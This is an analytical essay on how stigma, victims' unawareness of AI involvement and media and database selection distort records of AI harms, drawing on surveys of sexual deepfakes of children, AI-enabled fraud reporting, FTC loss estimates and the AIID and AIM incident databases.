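In *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) give the first national estimate of AI's role in online sexual abuse of children. They surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026, through an online panel with quotas for age, sex and place of residence.

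The researchers first asked everyone whether anyone had ever used the internet or a phone to share sexual images of them without their consent. They also asked whether an adult had ever asked respondents online to talk about sex or send sexual images. They then asked only those who said yes whether any of the incidents had involved AI, giving generated or manipulated images, altered voices and chatbots as examples. This order let respondents report the harm without knowing anything about AI.

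In the whole sample, 6.4% had had sexual images shared without consent, 11.3% had received a sexual request from an adult, and 14.9% had experienced at least one of these. Victims reported that AI was involved in 26.0% of the image cases and 8.6% of the requests. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* (2026), an announcement by the child-protection group that funded the work, described the image figure as "more than one in four cases". But the 95% confidence interval runs from 17.5% to 34.6%, or about one in six to one in three. About 120 respondents had had images shared, so the 26.0% represents roughly 30 teenagers.

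Cubitt told InDaily that the figure was an "underestimate" (*Child abuse reported to AI chat bots before SA parents*, 2026), mainly because the team counted anyone who answered "I don't know" or "Prefer not to say" to the AI question as a case without AI. Counting them this way can make the published share too low but not too high. In an invented example, 26 of 100 victims say yes, 54 say no and 20 don't know, so the published share is 26%. If all 20 uncertain cases involved AI, the true share would be 46%. If AI was as common among them as among the other 80, it would be 26 out of 80, or 32.5%.

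This rule probably leaves out more cases of sexual requests than of images. Cubitt and colleagues point out that a victim will probably know whether a photograph of them is real, but may not know that an adult used AI to look or sound younger.

However, the rule doesn't correct for mistaken or untrue yes answers. A teenager embarrassed about a real photograph may find it easier to call it a fake, and nobody checked the images. The first question may also have missed some deepfake victims. People who knew about a fake of themselves, but not that anyone had shared it, could correctly answer no and never reach the question on AI. People who didn't regard a fake as an image "of you" could also answer no and miss it. The 26% is probably too low, but that is a judgment about which errors are larger, because the coding rule alone doesn't settle it.

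The sample may also be biased, because fewer than 5% of the 39,196 invitations led to a usable response. Quotas make the respondents resemble young Australians in age, sex and location, but not in their willingness to answer questions about sexual abuse. If ashamed victims ignored the invitation or gave up partway, the survey misses some of the same people as the databases. Another 303 people started the questionnaire but did not finish it, slightly more than the 288 who reported either kind of abuse. The low response rate could also bias the result upwards, if people with abuse to report were keener to take part.

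### Did AI-made images really target boys?

Girls reported more abuse overall, but boys who had been victims were more likely to say that AI was involved. For shared images, 37.5% of male victims and 19.7% of female victims said so. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated abuse "disproportionately targeted boys", and Xinhua repeated the point in *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026).

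These are shares of victims, and fewer boys than girls were victims to begin with. Multiplying each share by the rate of image-sharing gives the risk for all boys and all girls:

$$\text{boys: } 5.0\% \times 37.5\% \approx 1.9\%, \qquad \text{girls: } 7.5\% \times 19.7\% \approx 1.5\%.$$

That is about 18 boys and 13 girls in the sample, which is no real difference. Including sexual requests widens the gap, to about 2.8% of boys and 1.7% of girls, but those percentages still represent only about 40 people.

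Boys may also be quicker to attribute an image to AI. In an American survey by Thorn, 44% of young men and boys had heard the term "deepfake nudes", compared with 35% of young women and girls. Girls might also be less willing to report a deepfake, even anonymously. The Australian figures are therefore weak evidence that boys are the main targets, but they are good evidence that boys are victims too, which matters because people often picture only girls.

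### Whom the teenagers told

Press coverage of the study focused on chatbots. Xinhua reported that 18.7% of victims had told an AI about their experience, compared with 13.2% who had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. Cubitt and colleagues describe the figures the same way in their text, but their chart gives both as percentages of the 188 victims who told anyone, not of all 288. The published margins of error are also about the right width for 188 people and too wide for 288. As shares of all victims, both figures are about a third lower.

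| Recipient | Share of the 188 who told someone | Approximate share of all 288 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 65.7% | 43% |
| Parents | 43.3% | 28% |
| A chatbot or other AI | 18.7% | 12% |
| Authorities, including teachers and helplines | 13.2% | 9% |
| Other family members | 6.7% | 4% |

About ten more people turned to chatbots than to authorities, and the two 95% intervals overlap widely. It is still striking that the numbers are close, given how new chatbots are. But telling a chatbot probably does little to get a harm into an incident database, since no teacher, officer or reporter hears about it.

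The proportion who told no human is also uncertain. Cubitt and colleagues put it at 35.4% of all victims in their findings but at "more than two-in-five" in their conclusion. They also write that only 18.9% of those who told an AI told a human as well. If so, about 28 of the roughly 35 teenagers who confided in an AI told nobody else, and about 44% of all victims told no human. That conflicts with the figures of 65.7% who told someone or something and 64.6% who told a human, which leave only about three people who confided in an AI alone. Either way, more than a third of victims told no human, but the claim that chatbots are replacing people as confidants depends on which figures are correct.

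Victims fairly often tell a friend but rarely tell an authority, which helps to explain why accounts of disclosure can sound contradictory. McGinn, Chereni and McGinnis (2026), in *A systematic review of the perceived barriers to and facilitators of technology...*, call disclosure rates for such abuse "exceptionally low", while about two-thirds of the Australian victims told someone. The low rate of disclosure to authorities matters more for an incident database, because a friend who keeps the secret creates no public record.

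All these disclosure figures combine AI and non-AI cases, and most of the victims had received sexual requests, whether or not an image of them was involved. The figures show how often teenagers tell someone about online sexual abuse in general, not about deepfakes in particular.

### The estimate of 1.2 million children

The most widely quoted number on sexual deepfakes of children comes from Disrupting Harm, a research project by the UN children's agency UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL. UNICEF's statement *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (4 February 2026) reports that "at least 1.2 million" children across 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one child in 25.

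UNICEF and the polling firm Ipsos ran nationally representative household surveys, each covering about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and one parent or caregiver per child. They asked the children how often in the past year someone had used AI to create fake sexual images or videos of them, and counted any answer other than "never" as yes. To estimate how many children were affected in each country, they multiplied the share of yes answers by the country's population of internet-using children.

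In September UNICEF published the figures for nine countries, which add up to 1.11 million children. The average share was 2%, from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia. With about 1,000 children surveyed per country, only about 180 said yes. About 30 of them were in Brazil, which accounts for 502,000 of the total. Even for a simple random sample, Brazil's 3% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so its estimate could plausibly range from about 330,000 to 670,000.

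UNICEF has good reason to suspect that the true number is higher than its estimate, since children may not know that a fake of them exists. But the number could also be lower, because a child may suspect a fake that nobody made or mistake ordinary photo editing for AI. "At least" is therefore too strong if it means a firm minimum. The estimate is still far better evidence of scale than a count of news stories, because the researchers surveyed children regardless of whether they had complained to anyone.

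UNICEF warns against ranking the countries because stigma and children's awareness of what counts as abuse influence what they tell an interviewer. A low figure may mean that a country has little abuse, or that its children find abuse especially hard to talk about.

UNICEF also asked about disclosure, but the published results leave out AI-made images. They cover seven other forms of abuse in 21 countries, from surveys between 2020 and 2025. On average, children had told nobody about 41% of cases and had told the police, a social worker or a helpline about fewer than 1%. They most often told friends, in 23% of cases. A child who experienced three forms of abuse counts as three cases. The most common form was unwanted sexual pictures or videos, which a child may see less reason to report than a fake of her own body.

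When UNICEF asked why children had told nobody, 25% of the answers were that they did not know where to go or whom to tell. Embarrassment or shame came second at 18%, and a belief that the incident was not serious enough came third at 13%. Another 7% of answers concerned getting into trouble. On this evidence, stigma is a major reason for silence, but publicising a phone number might help about as many children as ending victim-blaming. Shame and not knowing where to go may also be hard to separate, because a child who is ashamed to ask about help is less likely to find out where it is.

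*Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia* (Ghai, Vuorre and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that practical knowledge matters. It used answers from 11,912 children in 12 countries, collected in the project's first round, which ended before AI image tools were widely available. Children were more likely to disclose if they knew where to seek help after sexual assault, or if their parents talked openly with them about what they did online, according to LSE's summary, *New study finds one in six internet-using children across Africa and Asia* (2026). Neither link proves cause, since families that talk openly probably differ in many other ways.

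### What people expect to do, and what victims did

Most people who have never been the target of a deepfake think they would tell someone in authority. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, conducted in autumn 2024. About 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Researchers asked these 82 people what they had done about it, and 1,103 others what they would do.

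| Response | Others who said they would | Victims who did |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 62% | 34% |
| Report the person to the platform | 57% | 35% |
| Block the person | 56% | 48% |
| Report the person to the police | 53% | 21% |
| Report the person to the school | 42% | 23% |
| Tell friends they know offline | 26% | 23% |
| Tell friends they know only online | 13% | 21% |
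| Ignore it | 11% | 23% |

The gaps are largest for parents and police, who might blame, punish or start a formal process. They almost disappear for offline friends, and victims confided in online friends more often than the others expected to. This pattern is consistent with stigma, because an online friend is unlikely to meet the victim's family or teachers.

However, the two columns describe different people. None of the 82 victims said beforehand what they would do, so the table does not show that anyone failed to act as they had expected. People may give the responsible answer to a hypothetical question. They may also imagine a picture that the whole school has seen, while some victims were dealing with a crude fake that one classmate deleted the same day. Age alone does not explain the gap, at least for telling a parent. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 72% of non-victims expected to tell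 a parent and 48% of victims did. Among 18- to 20-year-olds, the figures were 44% and 15%.

A fifth of the victims Thorn surveyed said they had reported the person to the police, while fewer than 1% of cases in UNICEF's surveys reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. Differences in the countries surveyed and the questions asked must explain part of the gap, but deepfakes may also be more likely to be reported to the police than most online sexual abuse.

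### Are AI-made images disclosed less than real ones?

Either answer is plausible. A deepfake victim may fear that nobody will believe the image is fake, or that people will dismiss the harm because it is fake. But she has no real photograph to explain and can truthfully say that she did nothing.

Among the Australian teenagers, AI was involved in 14.9% of respondents' own experiences but in only 10.8% of those they had heard about from friends. This difference may mean that victims are less likely to tell friends about the abuse when AI was involved. But a friend might also describe the abuse without mentioning AI, and the intervals for the two percentages overlap.

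Thorn's survey gives the clearest hint in the other direction. Among teenage deepfake victims, 76% told somebody offline, compared with 46% of teenagers in its earlier study of a broad range of online sexual interactions. Thorn cautions that the two studies are not directly comparable. The earlier one included much milder experiences, and the new one had only 45 teenage victims. Of the 37 victims aged 18 to 20, only 32% told somebody offline.

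Across all ages, 43% of the deepfake victims in Thorn's sample told nobody offline. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational study of adults, cites an earlier survey of image-based sexual abuse in general in which a similar share of victims, 43.9%, had told no one. In another survey it cites, 73% had not turned to anyone for help, so the wording of the question can matter more than any difference between real and fake images.

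In seven of the nine countries in UNICEF's figures, more children reported an AI-made sexual image of themselves than reported that someone had shared sexual images of them without permission. In Pakistan the shares were 1.2% and 0.1%, or about twelve children and one. Children may find a fake easier to admit to an interviewer because it does not imply that they ever posed. But AI-made images may also just be more common, and the AI question counted fakes that nobody had shared.

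Overall disclosure in Australia has not fallen since AI image tools spread. *Disclosure of online child sexual victimisation* (Mathews, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2021, 64.3% of people whose images had been shared had told someone, as had 59.2% of those who had received sexual requests from adults. The 2026 figure for the two combined was 65.7%. This is weak evidence about AI cases, because they made up only about 15% of the 2026 total. If those victims had been half as likely to tell someone as the others, the overall rate would have dropped by only about five points, which a survey of this size could not detect.

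A direct test would compare disclosure by victims of real and AI-made images in the same survey, with the same questions. Cubitt and colleagues collected data on both disclosure and AI involvement, but only about 43 of their 288 victims said AI was involved. With a group that small, even a gap of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

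## Fraud victims who are embarrassed or do not know AI was used

Someone who sends money to a caller who sounds like her grandson may soon discover that it was a fraud but never learn how the caller copied his voice. She may be too embarrassed to report it. If she does report it, she may describe a person who was good at imitating him over a poor phone connection.

Shame can stop a fraud victim from complaining at all. A victim who doesn't know AI was used can still report the theft, but her complaint will look like one about an ordinary scam. Fraudsters have every reason to hide their tools, so much of this ignorance comes from concealment rather than low AI awareness.

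### Where victims complain

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, sponsored surveys in 2005, 2011 and 2017 on mass-market fraud, such as useless weight-loss products and bills for things nobody ordered. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) combined the three surveys. Victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of cases. They complained to the seller or manufacturer in 30% of cases and to a bank, card company or other payment provider in about 12%. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies.

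The median loss among these victims in the 2017 survey was $100, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), so many may have decided that an official complaint wasn't worth the trouble.

The complaint rate also varied with the type of fraud. About 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to an agency or a Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. If the two frauds were equally common, these complaints would make debt-relief fraud look at least 20 times as common. A buyer whose diet pills fail may blame her own willpower, or may never realise that the pills could not have worked. Anderson also found that more educated victims complained more, which is consistent with literacy, in the broad sense, playing a role, though more educated people usually have more money and confidence too.

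In the more recent Australian Cybercrime Survey, 10,335 adults were questioned online in 2024, and 9.5% had been victims of online fraud or scams in the past year, according to Roy Morgan, which did the fieldwork. *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026) found that 12.5% of the 2024 fraud victims made an official report about their latest incident, either to the police or to ReportCyber, a national website that forwards reports to the police. In 2025, 11.4% of respondents were fraud victims, and 13.7% of those made an official report. The difference between the two reporting rates could be due to chance.

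In 2025 about two-thirds of fraud victims sought help from a formal source, most often a bank or other financial institution, and only 11.4% sought no help. But just 1.1% turned to a media organisation. Banks and the other institutions that victims tell therefore probably know of many frauds that the news-based AI incident databases will never include.

The survey figures are hard to reconcile with official records. If 11.4% of Australia's roughly 21 million adults were victims and 13.7% of those made a report, there would be more than 300,000 official reports of fraud a year. ReportCyber received about 84,700 reports of all kinds of cybercrime in 2024–25. Some victims go to the police instead, but the police ask them to use ReportCyber, so this probably explains only part of the gap. Respondents may have counted other contacts as official reports, or fraud victims may be more common on online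 panels than in the population.

### Shame compared with other reasons for silence

Fraud.org, an American consumer service, says in its *Top Ten Scams Report* for 2021 that embarrassment, or fear of friends and relatives finding out, keeps many victims silent. The report is based on 4,309 complaints from people who did speak up, so it can't show how common this silence is. Voce and Morgan provide better evidence because the Australian survey asked 980 fraud victims why they had not made an official report, and allowed them to give several reasons.

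| Reason for not reporting fraud | Share of non-reporters |
|---|---|
| Did not think the authorities could do anything | 21.2% |
| Felt they could deal with it themselves | 21.0% |
| Did not know that reporting was an option | 20.6% |
| Did not know how or where to report | 17.2% |
| Felt ashamed or embarrassed | 16.0% |
| Did not regard it as a serious offence | 14.3% |
| Did not know or think it was a crime | 11.6% |
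| Felt they would not be believed | 5.9% |
| Cultural or language reasons | 4.6% |

Shame is a common reason for not reporting fraud, though several others are more common. Fewer non-reporting victims of the other cybercrimes in the survey, including online abuse and harassment, mentioned shame (between 5.1% and 9.9%).

About 86% of fraud victims did not report, and 16% of those mentioned shame, or roughly 14% of all victims. If they had all reported, the official reporting rate would have doubled from 13.7% to about 27.5%. This estimate favors the shame explanation, because some of them also had other reasons not to report. But a person too ashamed to tell the police may not admit to shame in a survey, or may not mention the fraud at all.

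Fraud victims were also more likely to report if they had lost money. Of those who had, 23.3% made an official report, while the overall rate implies that only about 8% of those who had lost nothing did. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Developing a harm index for individual victims of cybercrime* used the 2023 survey to score 17 types of cybercrime by harm, and found that the scores were strongly associated with reporting to the police.

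There is little evidence for the common image of the silent victim as an ashamed pensioner. Anderson found no significant relationship between age and complaining. In the 2025 Australian survey, 9.1% of fraud victims aged 65 or over made an official report, compared with 17.3% of those aged 25 to 34, but the differences between age groups were not statistically significant.

Other people submitted about 16% of the reports that the FTC received in 2024 for people aged 80 or over. The median loss in the reports submitted by others was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Older victims who hide a loss from their families cannot get their help in reporting it.

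### How the FTC estimates unreported losses

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The FTC's report from the previous year, which explains its method in detail, estimated losses of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion for 2024.

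The calculation starts with an estimate of how many victims complain. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2020) took nine FTC cases against companies and compared the consumers named in the case records with the complaints in Consumer Sentinel, the agency's complaint database. The share of victims who had complained was 2.0% in cases with an average loss below $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. Because the records name the victims, this method can find people who would never admit in a survey that they were defrauded. But it covers only schemes that the FTC took to court and that left a list of victims.

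The FTC then sorts reported losses by size and divides each amount by the assumed reporting rate:

$$\text{estimated losses} = \frac{\text{reported losses}}{\text{assumed reporting rate}}.$$

Using the rounded amounts in the FTC's report, the calculation for older adults in 2024 works out as follows.

| Loss per person | Reported losses | Low estimate (rate assumed) | High estimate (rate assumed) |
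|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.03 billion | $1.7 billion (2.0%) | $1.7 billion (2.0%) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.22 billion | $3.3 billion (6.7%) | $3.3 billion (6.7%) |
| $10,000 or more | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion (100%) | $76 billion (6.7%) |
| Total | $5.3 billion | $10.1 billion | about $81 billion |

The reported total in the table is more than twice the $2.4 billion that the FTC usually quotes for older adults in 2024. That figure includes only reports that gave the person's age. For the estimate, the agency assumes that reports without an age come from the same mix of age groups as other reports of similar losses. It also adds some complaints made to the FBI.

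Losses of $10,000 or more account for almost all of the gap between the high and low estimates. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large, so the reporting rate for such losses is a guess. The high estimate applies the 6.7% rate to them, while the low estimate assumes that every victim reports them. The complaint data could therefore cover anywhere from about 7% to 52% of the money older adults lost to fraud.

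Shame could matter most when people lose their savings. They have a strong reason to ask for help and perhaps a strong reason to hide what happened. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6,769 older people reported losing at least $100,000 that year, and their losses made up 70% of the age group's reported total. That count includes every victim if everyone with such a loss reports it, but if only 6.7% do, there would be about 101,000 victims.

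The method also applies a share of victims to a sum of money, which works only if the silent victims in each group lost about as much, on average, as those who complained. If shame increases with the size of the loss, the silent victims lost more, and the high estimate may still be too low.

The upper estimate has risen from $61.5 billion for 2023, as ABA Banking Journal's *FTC* (2024) reported, to $119.5 billion two years later. As with incident counts, part of that rise may reflect more reporting rather than more fraud. The US GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that agencies develop a government-wide estimate of scams, but the FBI disagreed.

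### Complaints that do not mention AI

Scaling up complaints doesn't correct for victims who never knew AI was used. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) bases its estimates on complaints to the FBI. It estimates 2025 losses to AI-enabled fraud, which it measured for the first time, at $6.3 billion.

The group's estimate for all online crime is just over seven times the losses reported to the FBI. Its estimate for crimes involving cryptocurrency, $80.7 billion, is also about seven times the reported $11.4 billion. If it used the same multiplier for AI, its $6.3 billion estimate comes from about $0.9 billion in losses from complaints that somebody had linked to AI. The multiplier accounts for victims who did not complain, but not for those who complained without realising that the voice they heard was cloned. If half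 of the reported AI fraud was not recognised as involving AI, the estimate would need to be twice as high, but the true fraction is unknown.

How easily people can recognise AI in a fraud depends partly on the evidence it leaves. A deepfake advertisement may stay online long enough for other people to examine it. A phone call usually leaves no recording, and a fluent message looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. In the FTC's data for 2024, older adults lost a median of $2,210 to frauds that began with a phone call, compared with $650 to those that began on social media. Most of those calls may not have involved AI, but where it was used, it would be hard to prove.

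Victims can also blame AI wrongly, as some respondents in the UK survey may have done. Embarrassment might make this mistake more common, since it may be easier to admit being fooled by a perfect digital copy than by a stranger with a good story.

### Why fraud still fills the AI Incident Database

Fraud ranks high in the MIT tracker's 2026 breakdown of AIID, which may seem odd if many victims stay silent or don't know AI was used. About 29 of the 108 entries (27%) in Atherton's roundup of February 2026 concerned fraud.

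Fraud can make up a large share of the records even if the database covers only a tiny fraction of frauds. Suppose that AI was used in 100,000 frauds worldwide during the three months of that roundup, and that each fraud entry stands for one fraud. The 29 fraud entries would then cover 0.03% of them. If there were a million frauds, the entries would cover 0.003%. Fraud would make up 27% of the roundup in both cases, because that share depends only on the 29 fraud entries and the 79 entries about other things, not on how many frauds AIID missed.

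These invented totals are not unrealistically high. Rijo reports that Consumer Sentinel received more than 3 million fraud reports in 2025, or about 750,000 a quarter. If AI played a part in 1% of them, that would be about 7,500 cases a quarter in the United States alone, not counting victims who never reported. Even if all 29 entries came from the United States, they would be about 0.4% of those cases.

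Counting victims instead of entries could give a much higher ratio. One of the roundup's entries covers 5,000 Swedish investors, who alone would be 5% of 100,000 victims. But under either count, fraud can rank near the top even when most of its victims are missing.

Some fraud cases may also enter the database without any defrauded person speaking up. A fake investment advertisement harms the celebrity whose face it uses as well as the people who pay. The celebrity knows at once that the video is fake, can denounce it without much shame and will easily find a reporter. A large company that loses money after a faked video call has staff who can investigate, although it also has a reputation to protect.

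This would mean that AIID's fraud entries centre more on celebrities and large companies than on ordinary victims, but the category totals cannot confirm it because they do not separate the person impersonated from the person who paid. The Swedish entry, however, is a clear case of ordinary people losing money.

The Australian survey offers mixed evidence on whether business people are more willing than others to report fraud. Among fraud victims who owned or managed a small or medium-sized business, 21.5% made an official report, compared with 11.3% of those who worked elsewhere. But the rate for owners and executives of large companies was 11.1%. These figures cover reports to the authorities, not to the press.

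A direct check would be to classify each fraud entry in AIID by who was impersonated, who lost money and who first told a reporter. If celebrities were the source of most entries, the number of fraud records could double because fraudsters had impersonated more celebrities, even if no more people had lost money.

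## How journalists, contributors and editors select incidents

Even if a victim recognises that AI was involved and is willing to talk, several other people must act before her case becomes a record. A reporter has to hear about it and think it worth a story. For AIID, somebody must then submit the story through a web form, and an editor must accept it. For AIM, software must find the article, classify it and match it to an event. A case can fail at any of these steps for reasons unrelated to the victim's shame or knowledge of AI.

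Some incidents become public without the victim disclosing them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) traced who first disclosed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC database. Victims and the general public, counted as one group, disclosed the most, ahead of investigators and authorities, AI companies and their customers, and whistleblowers. But that group includes bystanders, such as social media users who spotted a fake video, so the result doesn't show how often victims disclosed incidents themselves.

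### The people who fill AIID

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that AIID held in March 2025. Most submitters had sent one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database. In an earlier count, Paeth and colleagues credited 96 named submitters with more than 3,300 reports from about 1,200 websites. The articles come from many outlets, but a small group of people chose most of them.

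The interests of the people who submit reports can affect which harms look common. Seven incidents in the collection concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that this cluster partly reflects sampling, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press similarly added incidents from that country. Counts by topic or country therefore partly reflect what a few people happened to read, although these incidents would be missing without their efforts.

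The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranged from one to 58, is a poor measure of press attention. AIID's founders had hoped it would show how much interest an incident attracted, but one prolific submitter often adds many of an incident's reports. One such submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

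Nearly all the reports are in English. Cases from non-English-speaking countries do get in, such as the French interior decorator who reportedly sent $850,000 to a scammer posing as Brad Pitt, but it helps if they are striking enough for English-language media to repeat. A deepfake case that appears only in a Bengali newspaper is much less likely to be included. This makes it hard to infer stigma from a map of incidents. If a country has few recorded sexual deepfakes, its victims may be staying silent, or they may be talking to newspapers that no AIID contributor reads.

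### How AIM selects articles automatically

AIM uses software to find incidents rather than relying on what volunteers read, but the software can also miss incidents. According to the OECD, the process starts with events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition. A story about a harsh benefits office that never mentions an algorithm is unlikely to get such a tag, so AIM will probably miss cases where neither the victim nor the reporter knows that AI was involved.

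Language models filter about 1,000 tagged events a day and keep between 10 and 30. A small model first discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one checks the rest. At this stage both use only a summary of each event, so they can miss a harm that appears only deep in an article. The models then classify the full articles, and AIM gives the event the most common label. If two of an event's three articles read like warnings about the future, AIM lists the event as a hazard even if the third describes an actual injury.

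Another model writes the title, summary and list of affected groups from three articles, which are chosen with a preference for outlets that rank highly in their own country. The OECD says this balances popularity with fair geographical representation. But the choice of articles affects only how AIM describes an event it has already accepted, not which countries' events it finds.

The four-day window for adding articles suits a car crash better than a harm that emerges in stages. A school deepfake case may make the news when parents complain, again when police charge someone and again when legislators respond, so it could end up with several entries. AIM's software should catch some of these duplicates, because it compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones before creating an entry.

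Articles about a general pattern can also become entries, whether people or software select them. One AIID entry that Mengesha and colleagues counted is based on an American Psychological Association warning about chatbots on Character.AI. A sensitive subject that interests journalists can therefore produce entries without an identifiable victim.

### Children and workers in the records

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or plausibly endangered someone under 18. They took 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID, so their results mainly reflect how AIM selects incidents. Every account came through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came directly from a child.

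Jiao and colleagues classified 316 incidents as sexualisation and 131 as sexual exploitation, together a third of the total. They classified 79 as addiction or compulsive use and 36 as emotional distress. They caution that this ranking reflects what gets publicly reported, and that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot are probably under-counted.

The coding widens the gap because coders could assign only one individual-level harm to each incident. If a girl is distressed by a fake nude of herself, the incident is counted under sexualisation, not distress. This may also be why the stigmatisation category contains no incidents.

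A harm that children find hard to disclose makes up a third of the records, probably in part because other people disclose it. Police may find an adult who has generated thousands of abuse images, and researchers may find such images in a training dataset, without any child having to complain. Jiao and colleagues did not record who first reported each incident, so nobody can tell from their data how often this happened.

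Workers are also hard to find in the databases, even though they are mostly adults and some have unions to speak for them. Ledford searched AIM for US incidents between January 2023 and the start of August 2024 and found 600 that listed workers as affected. Of these, 35% concerned future threats, compared with 25% of all AIM incidents. Worker incidents were concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation, where 70% were future threats. The Hollywood strikes had received heavy coverage, and Ledford warns that relying on news may exaggerate the importance of such sectors. The label "workers" also covered engineers under pressure at AI companies, whom most readers would not expect it to include.

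AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched for keywords and then read the results. A search for "scheduling" found six incidents, all about software that manages shifts. A search for "compensation" found 33, but only 11 were about harm to workers. Articles about the same incident often framed it differently, and one might emphasise labour while another left it out. A policymaker searching the database for harms to workers can therefore miss some that are in it.

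Ledford's AIM figures predate the switch to language models in November 2024, so the same search might give different results now. Neither his study nor the one on children estimated how many people AI had harmed, so they show whose experiences are hard to find in the records but not how many are missing.

### Which themes gain and lose coverage

Press interest in different AI harms changes over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) sorted AIID's reports by topic in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of robot mishaps then fell sharply, while reports on self-driving cars kept growing. Journalists also turned to broader issues such as predictive policing. In 2023, ChatGPT and other generative AI brought another surge in coverage.

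More recent figures in Booth's article show that reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Better and cheaper deepfake tools must explain part of this shift. But the fall in reported discrimination is weak evidence that AI discriminates less, since victims often cannot know that an algorithm was involved, and journalists may be less likely to cover biased hiring tools now that such tools are no longer a novelty.

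The OECD's study of AIM divides its 14 themes, which include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, into those with increasing, intermittent and declining shares of coverage. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. If privacy stories rose from 200 to 240 while all stories rose from 1,000 to 2,000, privacy's share would drop from 20% to 12%. A policymaker who saw only the shares might conclude that the problem was shrinking.

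The number of recorded incidents also depends on the total amount of AI news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in AIM was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable.

### How a stigmatised harm can be over-represented

Journalists favour surprising and controversial stories, and many stigmatised harms are both. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is likely to make national news, especially if the family sues. Sexual deepfakes at a school are newsworthy because they involve children, sex and a new technology. Such coverage can raise a harm's ranking even if most of its victims never speak about it.

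Group cases have another advantage, because one person who speaks out can create a record that covers everyone affected. In Westfield, New Jersey, a 14-year-old student said she was among more than 30 girls whose photographs someone had manipulated. She and her mother campaigned publicly, and her account helped make the case one of the best-documented incidents in Richards and colleagues' study, although the police had not recovered any of the images.

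Suppose that each of 30 victims has a 5% chance of speaking publicly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%.$$

When a woman's former partner makes a deepfake of her alone, the chance is only 5%. Victims at a school would not really decide independently, since one girl's decision may encourage or frighten the others, but the difference is large enough that databases probably contain far too many school cases relative to cases with a single victim.

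Public figures get press coverage even more easily. When a deepfake of Tom Hanks appeared in advertisements, reporters wanted his response. Richards and colleagues tagged the groups harmed in each AIID incident, with prominent people as one category. The three largest groups, which overlapped, were the general public (39%), users (35%) and vulnerable people (34%), so prominent people were harmed in at most about a third of incidents. Many of the 44 scam incidents whose makers were unknown also used deepfakes of well-known people.

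Even if public figures were the targets of only a few per cent of the deepfakes in incident databases, that would be far above their share of the population. Part of that excess would reflect how often they are actually targeted, because scammers choose famous faces for their advertisements. To show that the databases over-represent public figures, a researcher would need to know how often people fake celebrities and how often they fake everyone else.

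A harm can make up too large a share of a database's incidents even when the database omits most of its victims. Suppose, for example, that sexual deepfakes have 10,000 victims, 100 of them public figures, and that AI wrongly refuses loans to 100,000 people.

| | True victims | Chance of inclusion | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of public figures | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Deepfakes of other people | 9,900 | 0.1% | about 10 |
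| Wrongly refused loans | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Sexual deepfakes make up about 9% of these harms but 75% of the records. Yet the records omit 99.9% of ordinary deepfake victims, and two-thirds of the victims they do include are famous. Anyone who used these records to design help for victims would be misled about who the victims are.

Reducing stigma would not correct the ranking. If ordinary deepfake victims became twice as likely to enter the database, their records would rise from 10 to 20, and the deepfake share would rise from 75% to 80%. The database would represent ordinary victims better, but its comparison of deepfakes with loan refusals would become less accurate. Sexual deepfakes can therefore rank high even while stigma keeps some victims out of the database, and their rank can rise without any increase in the harm.

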